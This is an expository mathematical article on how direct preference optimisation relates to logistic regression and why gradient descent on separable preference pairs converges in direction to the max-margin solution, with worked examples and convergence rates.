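# Directional convergence of direct preference optimisation to max-margin solutions on separable preference data

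## Background: the DPO loss and the idea of a margin

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one response as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a reward model to human judgements and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high reward. DPO minimises a single classification loss over a fixed set of pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

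DPO is still in everyday use. Two October 2026 technical reports on open models, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), describe a DPO stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 pipelines, which apply DPO after supervised fine-tuning and before a final stage of reinforcement learning.

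DPO uses the same loss as logistic regression. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear model is trained with this loss on data it can separate without error, its weights grow without bound while their direction converges to the separator with the widest margin. Whether DPO behaves the same way depends on what its margins are and on what "separable" means for preference data.

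### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, where w and l stand for winner and loser. In a toy example from the documentation of Hugging Face's open-source *DPO Trainer*, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected one is "green". Real responses are much longer, and often no human compares them. For the offline data in *Apertus 1.5*, 24 models answered the prompts, a judge model scored the answers, and the developers paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one. This produced 245,898 pairs. For 125,000 of the Olmo 3 pairs, the developers simply took the chosen response from a large model and the rejected one from a small model of the same family.

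To learn from such pairs one needs a model of how preferences arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. It assigns each response a score, here a reward r(x, y), and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

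Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If their rewards differ by 2, the response with the higher reward has an 88% chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 5, it has a 99.3% chance.

The preference probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. No finite difference gives a probability of exactly 1. Preference datasets often contain only one judgment per pair, and an infinite difference in reward best fits a comparison that always has the same result. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) made this point in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and concluded that the coefficient β, which is supposed to keep the model near its starting point, loses its effect.

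### From a reward to a ratio of probabilities

That coefficient comes from RLHF. Once developers have a reward function, they look for the model π that maximises

expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen model that is usually also the starting point of training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of responses under π has moved away from the one under π_ref. The positive number β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

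π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best model takes the reference probabilities and tilts them exponentially towards high reward. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very costly to estimate for a language model, so the formula looks useless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

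r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The awkward term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. The remaining term, β log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward. Any language model defines such a reward, given a reference model and a β, and DPO fits it to the preference pairs by maximum likelihood.

Azar and colleagues restate the result that DPO and RLHF share their global optimum when the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the RLHF reward is optimal. This result does not describe the path gradient descent takes, and on separable data there is no finite optimum to reach.

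### The loss and its gradient

Two quantities do most of the work from here on. The log-ratio gap h measures how much further the trained model favours the chosen response than the reference model did:

h = log[π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x)] − log[π_ref(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)].

The implicit reward margin is m = βh, the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses. The DPO loss on one pair is then

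loss = log(1 + exp(−m)),

which is the same thing as −log σ(m), the form most papers print.

Suppose the reference model gives "blue" a probability of 0.6 and "green" 0.03, a ratio of 20. After some training the probabilities are 0.66 and 0.0033, a ratio of 200. The gap h is log(200/20), about 2.3. With β = 0.1, the default in Hugging Face's trainer, m is only 0.23, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.585. The reference model already favoured "blue", but that does not lower the loss, because h measures only the change from the reference. h also depends on the ratio of the two probabilities and not on their size, so probabilities of 0.06 and 0.0003 would give the same loss, even though "blue" would be ten times less likely than under the reference. According to Hugging Face, DPO typically widens the margin by lowering the probability of the rejected response rather than raising that of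 the chosen one.

Terminology in this literature is inconsistent and easy to misread. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) calls h the "log-ratio gap", while Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, calls the same quantity, without β, the "implicit reward margin". Azar and colleagues write τ where others write β. Hugging Face's trainer logs the average of m, which includes β, as "rewards/margins".

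The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters is

−β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)].

A step of gradient descent goes in the opposite direction, so it makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) weights each pair by the probability that the implicit reward currently gives to the wrong order. Pairs the model ranks wrongly get a weight near 1, and pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin get very little. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting can make the language model degenerate. The reference model does not appear in the bracket and affects the gradient only through m, where it contributes a fixed number for each pair. Developers can compute these numbers once, before the first update.

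| Margin m | Gap h if β = 0.1 | Probability of the right order, σ(m) | Loss | Weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

When training starts from the reference model, every pair begins in the top row, with a loss of log 2 and a weight of one half. By m = 5, a pair's weight is about 75 times smaller. For large m the loss and the weight are both close to e^(−m), so each further unit of margin divides them by about 2.7, but neither reaches zero. Nearly all of DPO's limiting behaviour follows from this exponential tail.

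The large gaps in the second column can come from small shifts per token, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. A gap of 50 means that the odds between the two responses have shifted by a factor of e^50, or roughly 5 × 10^21. If both responses are 250 tokens long, that gap needs an average shift in log-probability of only 0.1 per token, upwards in the chosen response and downwards in the rejected one.

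Interpreting a value of β requires knowing which version of the loss it belongs to. Some developers divide each response's log-ratio by its length before multiplying by β, and they then use much larger coefficients. One experiment in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses β = 5, and the offline stage of *Apertus 1.5* uses β = 25. For two responses of 250 tokens each, a length-normalised β of 25 is equivalent to an ordinary β of 0.1.

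### Separable data and the widest margin

Separability is easiest to define for a linear classifier with weight vector w. Each training example is a vector d_i, and its margin is the inner product w·d_i. For ordinary classification, Soudry and colleagues flip the sign of the negative examples so that a positive margin always means a correct answer. This step is unnecessary for preference pairs, because d_i can be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The dataset is linearly separable if some w gives w·d_i > 0 for every i.

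If such a w exists, the logistic loss has no minimum. Scaling w up increases every margin and so lowers every term of the loss. The loss approaches zero only as the norm of w goes to infinity.

Usually a great many directions separate the data. The hard-margin support vector machine, a classical classifier, singles out one of them by solving

minimise ‖w‖² subject to w·d_i ≥ 1 for every i.

The max-margin direction is the unit vector u that makes the smallest of the products u·d_i as large as possible. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, pose the problem of finding this direction for DPO. Their d_i are differences between the gradients of the two log-probabilities, multiplied by β.

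For example, the vectors (2, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 3) are separable because any w that points strictly up and to the right has a positive dot product with all three. If u points along the diagonal, halfway between the axes, the margins are 1.41, 0.71 and 4.24, and (0, 1) has the smallest. Turning u towards (0, 1) until it points at (1, 2) changes the margins to 0.89, 0.89 and 4.02. This is the max-margin direction, because turning u any further would reduce the margin of (2, 0) and so lower the smallest margin. Removing (3, 3) would not change this direction, because the other two vectors alone determine it. Examples that carry positive weight in the solution are called support vectors, or support pairs when the data are preferences.

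"Margin" now has two slightly different meanings, which causes confusion in practice. The m in the DPO loss is a margin that grows with the weights, like the product w·d_i, which doubles when w doubles. The support vector machine maximises the smallest margin at fixed length, where the margin is u·d_i with u of length 1 and depends only on direction.

Directional convergence means that w(t)/‖w(t)‖, the weights at time t divided by their length, tends to a limit, whether or not the length itself does. Suppose training on the three arrows takes the weights through (1, 1.5), then (5, 9.5), then (50, 99.5), and they continue to grow without bound in this way. The ratio of the second coordinate to the first goes from 1.5 to 1.9 to 1.99, so the direction approaches that of (1, 2). The path runs parallel to the ray from the origin through (1, 2), and the fixed distance between them shrinks relative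 to the length of the weights.

Weights that diverge need not settle on a direction. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, mention a smooth function shaped like a Mexican hat on which the descent path spirals forever. They proved that the direction converges for a broad class of deep networks that already classify their training data perfectly. Their motivation was stability, since a network's predictions could keep changing no matter how long it was trained if the direction kept turning.

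A linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of w, since the sign of w·d_i ignores length. Large margins also come with standard guarantees about performance on new data, as the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains. For a language model, length matters too, because the margins determine the relative probabilities of the text it writes. If training has shifted the odds between "blue" and "green" by a factor of 10, doubling h makes that a factor of 100, which changes the model's probabilities but not the ranking of the two responses.

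This raises three questions about DPO. The first is which direction the parameters approach. Sasaki and Sato derive the max-margin direction for a linearised model, which replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the starting point, but a real network trained with a real optimiser may end up elsewhere. The second is whether the margins ever stop growing, and how large they get in runs of one epoch, as in the offline stage of Apertus 1.5, or three, the default in Hugging Face's trainer. The third is what effect β and the reference model, which the derivation introduced to limit how far the model could move, still have once every pair has a large positive margin.

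## Why gradient descent on a logistic loss tends to the max-margin direction

Scaling up any separating direction sends the logistic loss to zero, so the limiting loss is the same for all of them. Gradient descent tends to the one with the widest margin because of the path it takes.

For a linear model, training minimises the total loss L(w) = Σ ℓ(w·d_i) by repeating the step

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t)),

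where η is the step size and t counts the steps.

### The theorem

Soudry and colleagues need four conditions:

- The data are linearly separable.
- The loss ℓ is positive and falls steadily to zero as the margin grows. Its slope changes at a rate of at most some constant B (1/4 for the logistic loss) and does not fade to zero at very negative margins.
- The slope has an exponential tail. For large margins u, −ℓ′(u) lies between (1 − e^(−au))e^(−u) and (1 + e^(−bu))e^(−u) for some positive a and b.
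- The step size is below 2/(Bs²), where s is the largest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the d_i.

The logistic loss has slope −1/(1 + e^u) and meets the conditions on the loss. These conditions do not require convexity, and training can start anywhere. For the vectors (2, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 3) from the previous section, s² is about 20.6, so any η below 0.38 is small enough.

Under these conditions

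w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the hard-margin solution, the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The residual ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and never grows faster than log log t. Since log t grows faster than ρ(t) in either case, w(t)/‖w(t)‖ tends to ŵ/‖ŵ‖, the max-margin direction.

For the three vectors, ŵ = (1/2, 1), which gives them margins of 1, 1 and 4.5. Late in training, their margins therefore grow roughly like log t, log t and 4.5 log t. The length of ŵ is 1/γ, where γ is the largest value that a unit vector's smallest margin can take (0.89 here). The length of the weights therefore grows like (log t)/γ, which is faster when the data are separated by a smaller margin.

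For the logistic loss, *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the theorem to any constant step size, including steps so large that the loss goes up and down at first. The loss still falls like 1/t and the margin still tends to its maximum, although this may fail for other losses.

### From the gradient to the support vectors

The gradient of L is the sum of the vectors d_i, each multiplied by the negative number ℓ′(w·d_i). For any vector v that separates the data, every v·d_i is positive, so every term in the inner product of v with the gradient, Σ ℓ′(w·d_i)(v·d_i), is negative. The gradient is therefore never zero at a finite w, so training never reaches a point where it stops.

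Gradient descent with small steps on a smooth loss L drives the gradient to zero. Each step lowers L by at least a fixed multiple of the gradient's squared length, and L can't go below zero, so the squared lengths have a finite sum. The gradient's inner product with the separating direction v therefore also tends to zero. The terms of this inner product all have the same sign and can't cancel, so each slope ℓ′(w·d_i) must tend to zero, which requires every margin to go to infinity. Hence the weights grow without bound and the loss tends to zero.

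As the margins grow, fewer and fewer examples have much effect on the gradient. When an example's margin is large, its weight in the gradient is close to e^(−margin). Suppose one margin is always 10% larger than another. At margins of 5 and 5.5, the example with the smaller margin has about 1.6 times the weight of the other. At 50 and 55, it has about 148 times the weight.

So if the direction of w settles, the examples with the smallest margin in that direction end up supplying practically the whole gradient. Each update is then close to a non-negative combination of those examples. Because the weights grow without bound, the accumulated updates swamp the starting point, and the limiting direction is itself a non-negative combination of the same examples. Scaling it to make its smallest margin 1 gives a vector ŵ with

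ŵ = Σ α_i d_i, where α_i ≥ 0, and α_i = 0 whenever ŵ·d_i > 1.

These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions for the hard-margin problem, the standard test for an optimum under constraints. The problem is convex, so a vector that passes the test is the solution. For the three vectors the combination is

(1/2, 1) = ¼·(2, 0) + 1·(0, 1) + 0·(3, 3).

This argument assumes that the direction settles. To prove this, Soudry and colleagues guess the path, subtract the guess from the actual path and show that the difference stays bounded. The proof is short for the exponential loss e^(−u) and infinitely small steps, a limit known as gradient flow. The guessed path is ŵ log t + w̃, where w̃ is a fixed vector with exp(−d_i·w̃) = α_i for every support vector d_i. On this path, each support vector has weight exp(−log t − d_i·w̃) = α_i/t. Together the support vectors move the parameters at velocity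 Σ α_i d_i/t = ŵ/t, which is the velocity of ŵ log t, and this match is the source of the logarithm in the theorem.

Now let r(t) be the difference between the actual path and the guess. Half the squared length of r changes at a rate with two parts:

- A support vector contributes (α_i/t)·z(e^(−z) − 1), with z = d_i·r. This is never positive, whatever the sign of z, so support vectors never push the weights further from the guessed path.
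- The other examples together contribute at most a constant times t^(−θ), where θ is the smallest value of ŵ·d_i among them. Since θ is greater than 1 (4.5 in the example), the total over all time is finite.

The difference r therefore stays bounded. The proof for finite steps and the logistic loss follows the same plan, with more error terms to control.

### The residual equation

With finite steps, the equation for w̃ also contains the step size:

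η exp(−d_i·w̃) = α_i for every support vector i.

Soudry and colleagues prove that ρ(t) converges to a solution w̃ of this equation for almost all datasets in which the support vectors span the same space as the full data. If the support vectors span a smaller space, ρ(t) is still bounded for almost all datasets, but the theorem doesn't give its limit. If training averages the loss over n examples instead of summing it, η/n replaces η.

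Taking logarithms gives the late margin of a support vector:

d_i·w(t) ≈ log t + log(η/α_i) = log(ηt/α_i).

The margins of all support vectors grow at the same rate, but they do not become equal. In the example the α's are 1/4 and 1, so the margin of (2, 0) stays log 4, or about 1.39, above that of (0, 1). This constant gap becomes negligible only relative to log t. The step size appears only in the product ηt, so late in training, doubling it has the same effect as doubling the number of steps.

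The equation determines the component of w̃ in the span of the support vectors, and this component does not depend on the starting point. If the support vectors span the data, gradient descent never moves the weights perpendicular to that span, so the perpendicular component of w̃ equals that of the starting point.

### Why the direction settles so much later than the loss

Late in training, each support vector contributes about α_i/(ηt) to the loss, so the loss falls like 1/t. The direction converges far more slowly. The residual stays about the same size while ‖w‖ grows like log t, so the distance between w/‖w‖ and the max-margin direction shrinks only like 1/log t. For small angles, the cosine of the angle between them is below 1 by about half the angle squared, so this gap shrinks like 1/log² t. The smallest margin of w/‖w‖ approaches γ like 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues constructed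 an example showing that these rates can't be improved, apart from log log factors.

For gradient flow with the exponential loss, setting η = 1 in the residual equation gives w̃ = (log 2, 0) for the three vectors, so w(t) is close to (½ log t + log 2, log t) late in training.

| Time t | Loss | Length of w | Angle to the max-margin direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 1.25 × 10⁻² | 5.5 | 6.5° |
| 10⁴ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 10.6 | 3.3° |
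| 10⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 15.8 | 2.3° |
| 10⁸ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ | 20.9 | 1.7° |

Halving the angle to the max-margin direction requires roughly squaring the training time. Between t = 10⁴ and t = 10⁸, for example, the loss falls by a factor of 10,000 while the angle only halves. Reaching an angle of ε requires a loss of about e^(−C/ε), where C is a constant that depends on the data, so the direction converges exponentially more slowly than the loss. Soudry and colleagues conclude that further training can still improve the classifier after it stops making errors on the training set, even while the loss on held-out data rises.

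All of these rates concern late training. In *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, Bao (2026) proved that the weights become partly aligned with the max-margin direction long before the late rates would suggest. With examples scaled to length at most 1, the guarantee reaches a cosine of about γ in general and about √γ for favourable data. Even the second is modest, since for γ = 0.1 a cosine of √γ means an angle of about 72 degrees. In Bao's simulations the cosine quickly rises well above γ, but explaining this remains an open problem.

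The direction converges even more slowly on degenerate datasets, where some example attains the smallest margin even though its α is zero. For the dataset {(1, 0), (1, 1)}, the hard-margin solution is (1, 0), which gives both examples a margin of 1. This solution equals the first example, so the second has α = 0. The second example still pushes w₂ upwards at a rate of about e^(−w₂)/t, so w₂ grows like log log t and the direction error is of order log log t/log t. Data drawn from a continuous distribution are degenerate with probability zero.

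### Data that are only partly separable

The theorem requires one direction that classifies every example correctly. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) describes how gradient descent behaves on any dataset, separable or not. The paper first splits the examples into two parts. An example belongs to the separable part if some vector gives it a positive margin without giving any other example a negative one. The sum of these vectors classifies the whole separable part correctly and gives every other example a margin of zero. The remaining examples conflict, because any vector that classifies one of them correctly misclassifies another.

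The conflicting examples span a space S. Their total loss within S is minimised at a unique finite point v̄, and the part of the weights that lies in S converges to v̄. The part perpendicular to S grows like log t, and its direction tends to ū, the max-margin direction of the separable examples after they are projected onto that perpendicular space. Gradient descent therefore follows a ray that starts at v̄ and points in the direction ū.

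In one example, the vectors are (1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (1, 1), where the first three could represent three judges who split two to one over the same pair of responses. Those three conflict, so S is the horizontal axis. The best finite value of the first coordinate of the weights is log 2, which gives the majority verdict a probability of 2/3. The example (1, 1) is separable, and its projection orthogonal to S is (0, 1), so the second coordinate grows without bound. On its own, (1, 1) would make the weights grow along the diagonal, but the disagreement keeps the first coordinate bounded.

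Ji and Telgarsky start from zero weights and, for partly separable data, use step sizes that shrink like 1/√t. They bound the squared direction error by a multiple of log log t/log t. For fully separable data, this guarantee is weaker than that of Soudry and colleagues. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* shows that the weights stay bounded within S for any constant step size as well.

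### What the exponential tail contributes

Suppose −ℓ′(u) falls like 1/u² instead of e^(−u). An example whose margin is 4.5 times the smallest then has about 1/20 of the gradient weight of the example with the smallest margin, and this fraction stays the same as the norm of the parameter vector grows. The examples with larger margins therefore never become negligible, which *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives as the reason why losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the max-margin direction.

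A 1/u² tail also fails to give the support vectors the relative weights that the max-margin direction requires. In the example, the KKT conditions require (0, 1) to have four times the weight of (2, 0). Under an exponential tail, a constant margin difference of log 4 produces that ratio, and this difference becomes negligible relative to the margins as they grow. Under a 1/u² tail, one margin would have to be twice the other, but the max-margin direction makes them equal. With the 1/u² slope, the limiting direction is about (1, 1.25), roughly 12 degrees from (1, 2).

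Gradient descent can tend to the max-margin direction even if the loss's tail isn't exactly exponential. Nacson and colleagues prove this for a broad family of losses whose slopes fall faster than any power of the margin. For this general family, they assume that the loss tends to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. Soudry and colleagues did not need these assumptions for exponential tails. By contrast, gradient descent on the hinge loss, which is exactly zero beyond a certain margin, typically stops at a finite point that depends on the initial weights.

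With a fixed step size, the gap between the smallest margin and γ shrinks as 1/log t for the exponential tail, and no other tail in this family gives a faster rate. A lighter tail such as exp(−u²) makes the gradient vanish sooner, so the margins grow only like √(log t) and the guaranteed rate slows to 1/√(log t). Somewhat heavier tails, such as exp(−√u), also give a 1/log t rate, but with a worse constant.

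Much of the slowness comes from keeping the step size fixed while the gradient shrinks along with the loss. Nacson and colleagues also analysed steps that divide the gradient by the current loss, with η falling like 1/√t. For the exponential loss, the margin gap then shrinks at least as fast as log t/√t. Dohmatob (2020), in *Implicit bias of any algorithm*, proved that the distance between a unit-length separator found by any algorithm and the max-margin direction is at most 2√(gap/γ). The direction error therefore falls at least as fast as √(log t)/t^(1/4).

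## DPO rewritten as logistic regression on differences between responses

The theorem of Soudry and colleagues covers margins that are linear in the weights. The log-probability of a response isn't linear in the weights, even in very simple language models, because the softmax divides by a sum over all the alternatives, which also depends on the weights. But DPO only compares responses to the same prompt. For one family of models, the sum cancels in that comparison, so DPO is exactly logistic regression. For an actual network, the reduction works only after replacing the network with a linear approximation.

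### Log-linear policies

A log-linear policy gives every response a fixed feature vector φ(x, y) and turns a linear score into a probability ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the rule that chooses a response):

π(y | x) = exp(w·φ(x, y)) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of exp(w·φ) over all possible responses to x. Training changes the weights w and leaves the features alone. Both responses in a pair share Z(x), so it cancels:

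log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) = w·φ(x, y_w) − w·φ(x, y_l) = w·d,

where d = φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l) is the pair difference vector.

If the reference model is also log-linear, with weights w_ref, the log-ratio gap is (w − w_ref)·d. Writing v = β(w − w_ref) turns the total DPO loss into

Σ log(1 + exp(−v·d_i)).

This is logistic regression with no intercept and only positive labels. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) gives the same reduction for pairs in arbitrary order, with a binary label for which response was preferred.

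The choice of reference model determines whether a constant remains in the margin. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, use a uniform reference, which amounts to w_ref = 0. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, allow any reference model, which training then tilts by a log-linear factor.

| Trained policy, before normalising | Reference model | Margin m |
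|---|---|---|
| exp(w·φ) | uniform | βw·d |
| exp(w·φ) | exp(w_ref·φ), normalised | β(w − w_ref)·d |
| π_ref · exp(w·φ) | any | βw·d |
| exp(w·φ) | any | βw·d − β log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] |

In the last row, the reference model adds a fixed number, called an offset, to each pair's margin, and no change of variables is guaranteed to remove it.

Without offsets, the theorem applies directly. Gradient descent on w with step size η is gradient descent on v with step size ηβ², since one factor of β comes from the gradient and the other from the definition of v. The theorem's step-size condition becomes ηβ² < 8/s², with s as before. If the pairs are separable, v(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t), where ŵ is the hard-margin solution for the vectors d_i. The policy's weights are w_ref + v(t)/β, and their direction converges to that of ŵ because w_ref stays fixed while v grows.

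This conclusion does not depend on where the labels came from, because the max-margin theorem involves only the finite list of vectors d_i. Zhou and colleagues want to estimate a true parameter, so they need the stronger assumptions that Bradley-Terry probabilities generated the labels, that the optimal policy is itself log-linear, and that its weights have bounded length.

DPO also avoids a complication that intercepts cause in ordinary classifiers. Soudry and colleagues prove their theorem for predictors without an intercept. Adding one as a constant feature changes the solution, because the intercept then counts towards the length that the max-margin problem minimises. In DPO, a constant feature has the same value for both responses, so it cancels out of d, as does any feature that depends only on the prompt.

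The simplest log-linear policy is a lookup table with a separate score for every prompt and response. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats it as the case where φ is a one-hot vector with a separate position for each prompt and response. The difference vector d then has one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere. Pairs from different prompts have orthogonal difference vectors, so training on one prompt doesn't change the scores for another.

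One-token answers are closer to practice. A language model ends in an unembedding matrix with one row per token, and a token's score is the inner product of its row with the model's final hidden state. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) analyses DPO in this setting for the answers "Yes" and "No". If the hidden states stay fixed, the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" are linear in the difference between the two tokens' rows. On separable data, DPO then converges to the widest-margin split between the hidden states of prompts whose chosen answer is "Yes" and those whose chosen answer is "No".

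Ramesh and colleagues liken a log-linear policy to fine-tuning only a model's last layer. The two are equivalent for one-token responses. A longer response is a sequence of softmax choices, each with a normaliser that depends on the preceding text. After the first token at which the chosen and rejected responses differ, the normalisers differ too, so they do not cancel and the margin is not linear in the last layer's weights. Length normalisation also prevents cancellation in a log-linear policy, unless both responses have the same length, because it divides log Z(x) by the length of each response.

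### Two pairs worked through

Cai and colleagues illustrate their model with a small programming task, which is to return the largest integer in a list. The correct answer is max(xs). One wrong answer, min(xs), returns the smallest integer. Another, max(0, max(xs)), is a near miss that fails only when every integer is negative, in which case it returns 0.

Suppose each answer has two features. The first is −1 if the answer contains the mistaken lower bound of zero, and 0 otherwise. The second is +1 for taking the maximum and −1 for taking the minimum. (Cai and colleagues use the same two features in the opposite order, with one sign reversed.) The correct answer then has features (0, 1), the near miss (−1, 1) and the minimum (0, −1). Pairing the correct answer with each wrong one gives two difference vectors:

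- d₁ = (1, 0) for the near miss
- d₂ = (0, 2) for the minimum

Let w be the change in the weights since the start of training at the reference model, so that w(0) = 0. The margins are m₁ = βw₁ and m₂ = 2βw₂. Under gradient flow they grow independently:

dm₁/dt = β²σ(−m₁) and dm₂/dt = 4β²σ(−m₂).

The factor of 4 is the squared length of d₂. The longer vector makes its weight move twice as fast, and each unit of that weight adds twice as much margin. With u₁ = exp(m₁) and u₂ = exp(m₂), the solutions satisfy

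u₁ + log u₁ = β²t + 1 and u₂ + log u₂ = 4β²t + 1.

The hard-margin solution is ŵ = (1, 1/2), so the ratio w₂/w₁ should tend to 1/2.

| β²t | m₁ (near miss) | m₂ (minimum) | w₂/w₁ | Angle to the max-margin direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first step) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 36.9° |
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.31 | 1.48 | 29.3° |
| 10 | 2.18 | 3.62 | 0.83 | 13.2° |
| 100 | 4.57 | 5.98 | 0.65 | 6.6° |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 8.29 | 0.60 | 4.4° |
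| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 15.20 | 0.55 | 2.3° |

The order of the two weights reverses during training. At the start, every pair's difference vector is scaled by one half in the gradient, so the first update follows the mean difference vector, as Cai and colleagues point out for their model in general. Here the mean points along (1, 2), and the pair with the longer vector contributes more to the update. Its margin grows faster at first, so its gradient shrinks sooner. The two weights are equal at β²t ≈ 4.3, and from then on w₁ is larger. In the limit the margins grow at the same rate, which requires twice as much weight on the feature where the responses differ by half as much. The model first learns mainly to avoid taking the minimum, but the limiting direction puts more weight on avoiding the near miss.

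Most of the turn happens early, and the rest takes extraordinarily long. For large t the ratio is about

w₂/w₁ ≈ 1/2 + (log 2)/log(β²t).

The ratio falls to 0.51 only when log(β²t) = 100 log 2, which means β²t = 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. With β = 0.1, t must be another 100 times larger. At β²t = 1,000, the ratio is still 20% above its limit, although both pairs already have margins of about 7 or more and losses of about 0.001 or less.

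### Gradients as features

Sasaki and Sato extend the reduction to neural networks by expanding each margin to first order around the parameters θ₀ where training starts:

m_i(θ) ≈ b_i + Φ_i·Δθ, where Δθ = θ − θ₀ and b_i = m_i(θ₀).

The vector Φ_i is β times a pair difference vector whose features are gradients, namely the gradient of log π(y_w | x) minus the gradient of log π(y_l | x), both taken at θ₀. It has one entry per parameter, which means billions of entries for a modern language model. Each entry measures how fast the pair's margin changes with that parameter. The approximation keeps these vectors fixed, although in the network they change as the parameters move.

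If training starts at the reference model, b_i = 0 and the expansion can be turned into a proper log-linear policy, as Cai and colleagues show. They multiply the reference probability of each response by exp(Δθ·g(x, y)), where g is the gradient of the response's log-probability at θ₀, and normalise the result. The normaliser cancels within each pair, as before, leaving the margin Φ_i·Δθ. At Δθ = 0, this policy has the same probabilities and gradients as the network. The gradients match because probabilities sum to 1, so g averages to zero under the reference model and the normaliser contributes nothing at first order.

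Sasaki and Sato then follow gradient flow on the total loss. At each moment the parameters move at velocity Σ σ(−m_i)Φ_i. Since the Φ_i are constant, only the weights σ(−m_i) need integrating:

Δθ(T) = Σ A_i(T)Φ_i, where A_i(T) is the integral of σ(−m_i) from time 0 to T.

A_i is the total gradient weight that pair i has received. It stops growing early if training quickly ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, but keeps growing if the pair stays difficult. The formula also confines the update to the span of the vectors Φ_i, which has at most 1,000 dimensions for 1,000 pairs, however many parameters the network has.

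In the programming example, A₁ = m₁/β² and A₂ = m₂/(4β²). The near-miss pair has half of the total weight just after training starts and 77% at β²t = 1,000. Its share tends to 80%, because the hard-margin solution is 1·d₁ + ¼·d₂. Sasaki and Sato note that the A_i, divided by the length of Δθ, converge in the same way to the coefficients of the max-margin solution. They track the A_i in language models to see which pairs matter.

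Their Lemma 1 gives the limiting direction. It starts from Assumption 1, which is that some Δθ and some γ > 0 satisfy Φ_i·Δθ + b_i ≥ γ for every pair. Under this assumption, the lemma applies the theorem of Soudry and colleagues and concludes that Δθ(T)/‖Δθ(T)‖ tends to the vector u that solves

maximise, over ‖u‖ ≤ 1, the smallest of the numbers Φ_i·u + b_i.

With b_i = 0 this is the ordinary max-margin problem, and the lemma is correct for the linearised model.

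### Why offsets should drop out

With nonzero offsets, the formula in Lemma 1 generally does not give the limit. A parameter change of length R in direction u gives pair i a margin of R(Φ_i·u) + b_i, which becomes Φ_i·u + b_i/R after dividing by R. The formula describes the case R = 1, but training on separable data sends R to infinity, so b_i/R goes to zero.

The same conclusion follows from the path that gradient flow takes. Late in training, a pair's weight in the gradient is close to exp(−b_i − Φ_i·Δθ), so the offset multiplies it by the constant exp(−b_i). For the exponential loss, the guessed path is still ŵ log t + w̃, where ŵ is the hard-margin solution for the Φ_i without offsets. Only the equation for the fixed vector w̃ changes. For each support pair it becomes

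exp(−b_i − Φ_i·w̃) = α_i.

With that change the proof goes through as before. The offsets shift the path by a bounded amount and leave its direction unchanged.

If some vector c satisfies Φ_i·c = b_i for every pair, training from zero with the offsets b_i is the same as training from c without them. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues holds from any starting point, so it applies here too. Such a c always exists when the Φ_i are linearly independent. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) uses this argument for classifiers whose loss adds a constant to each class score.

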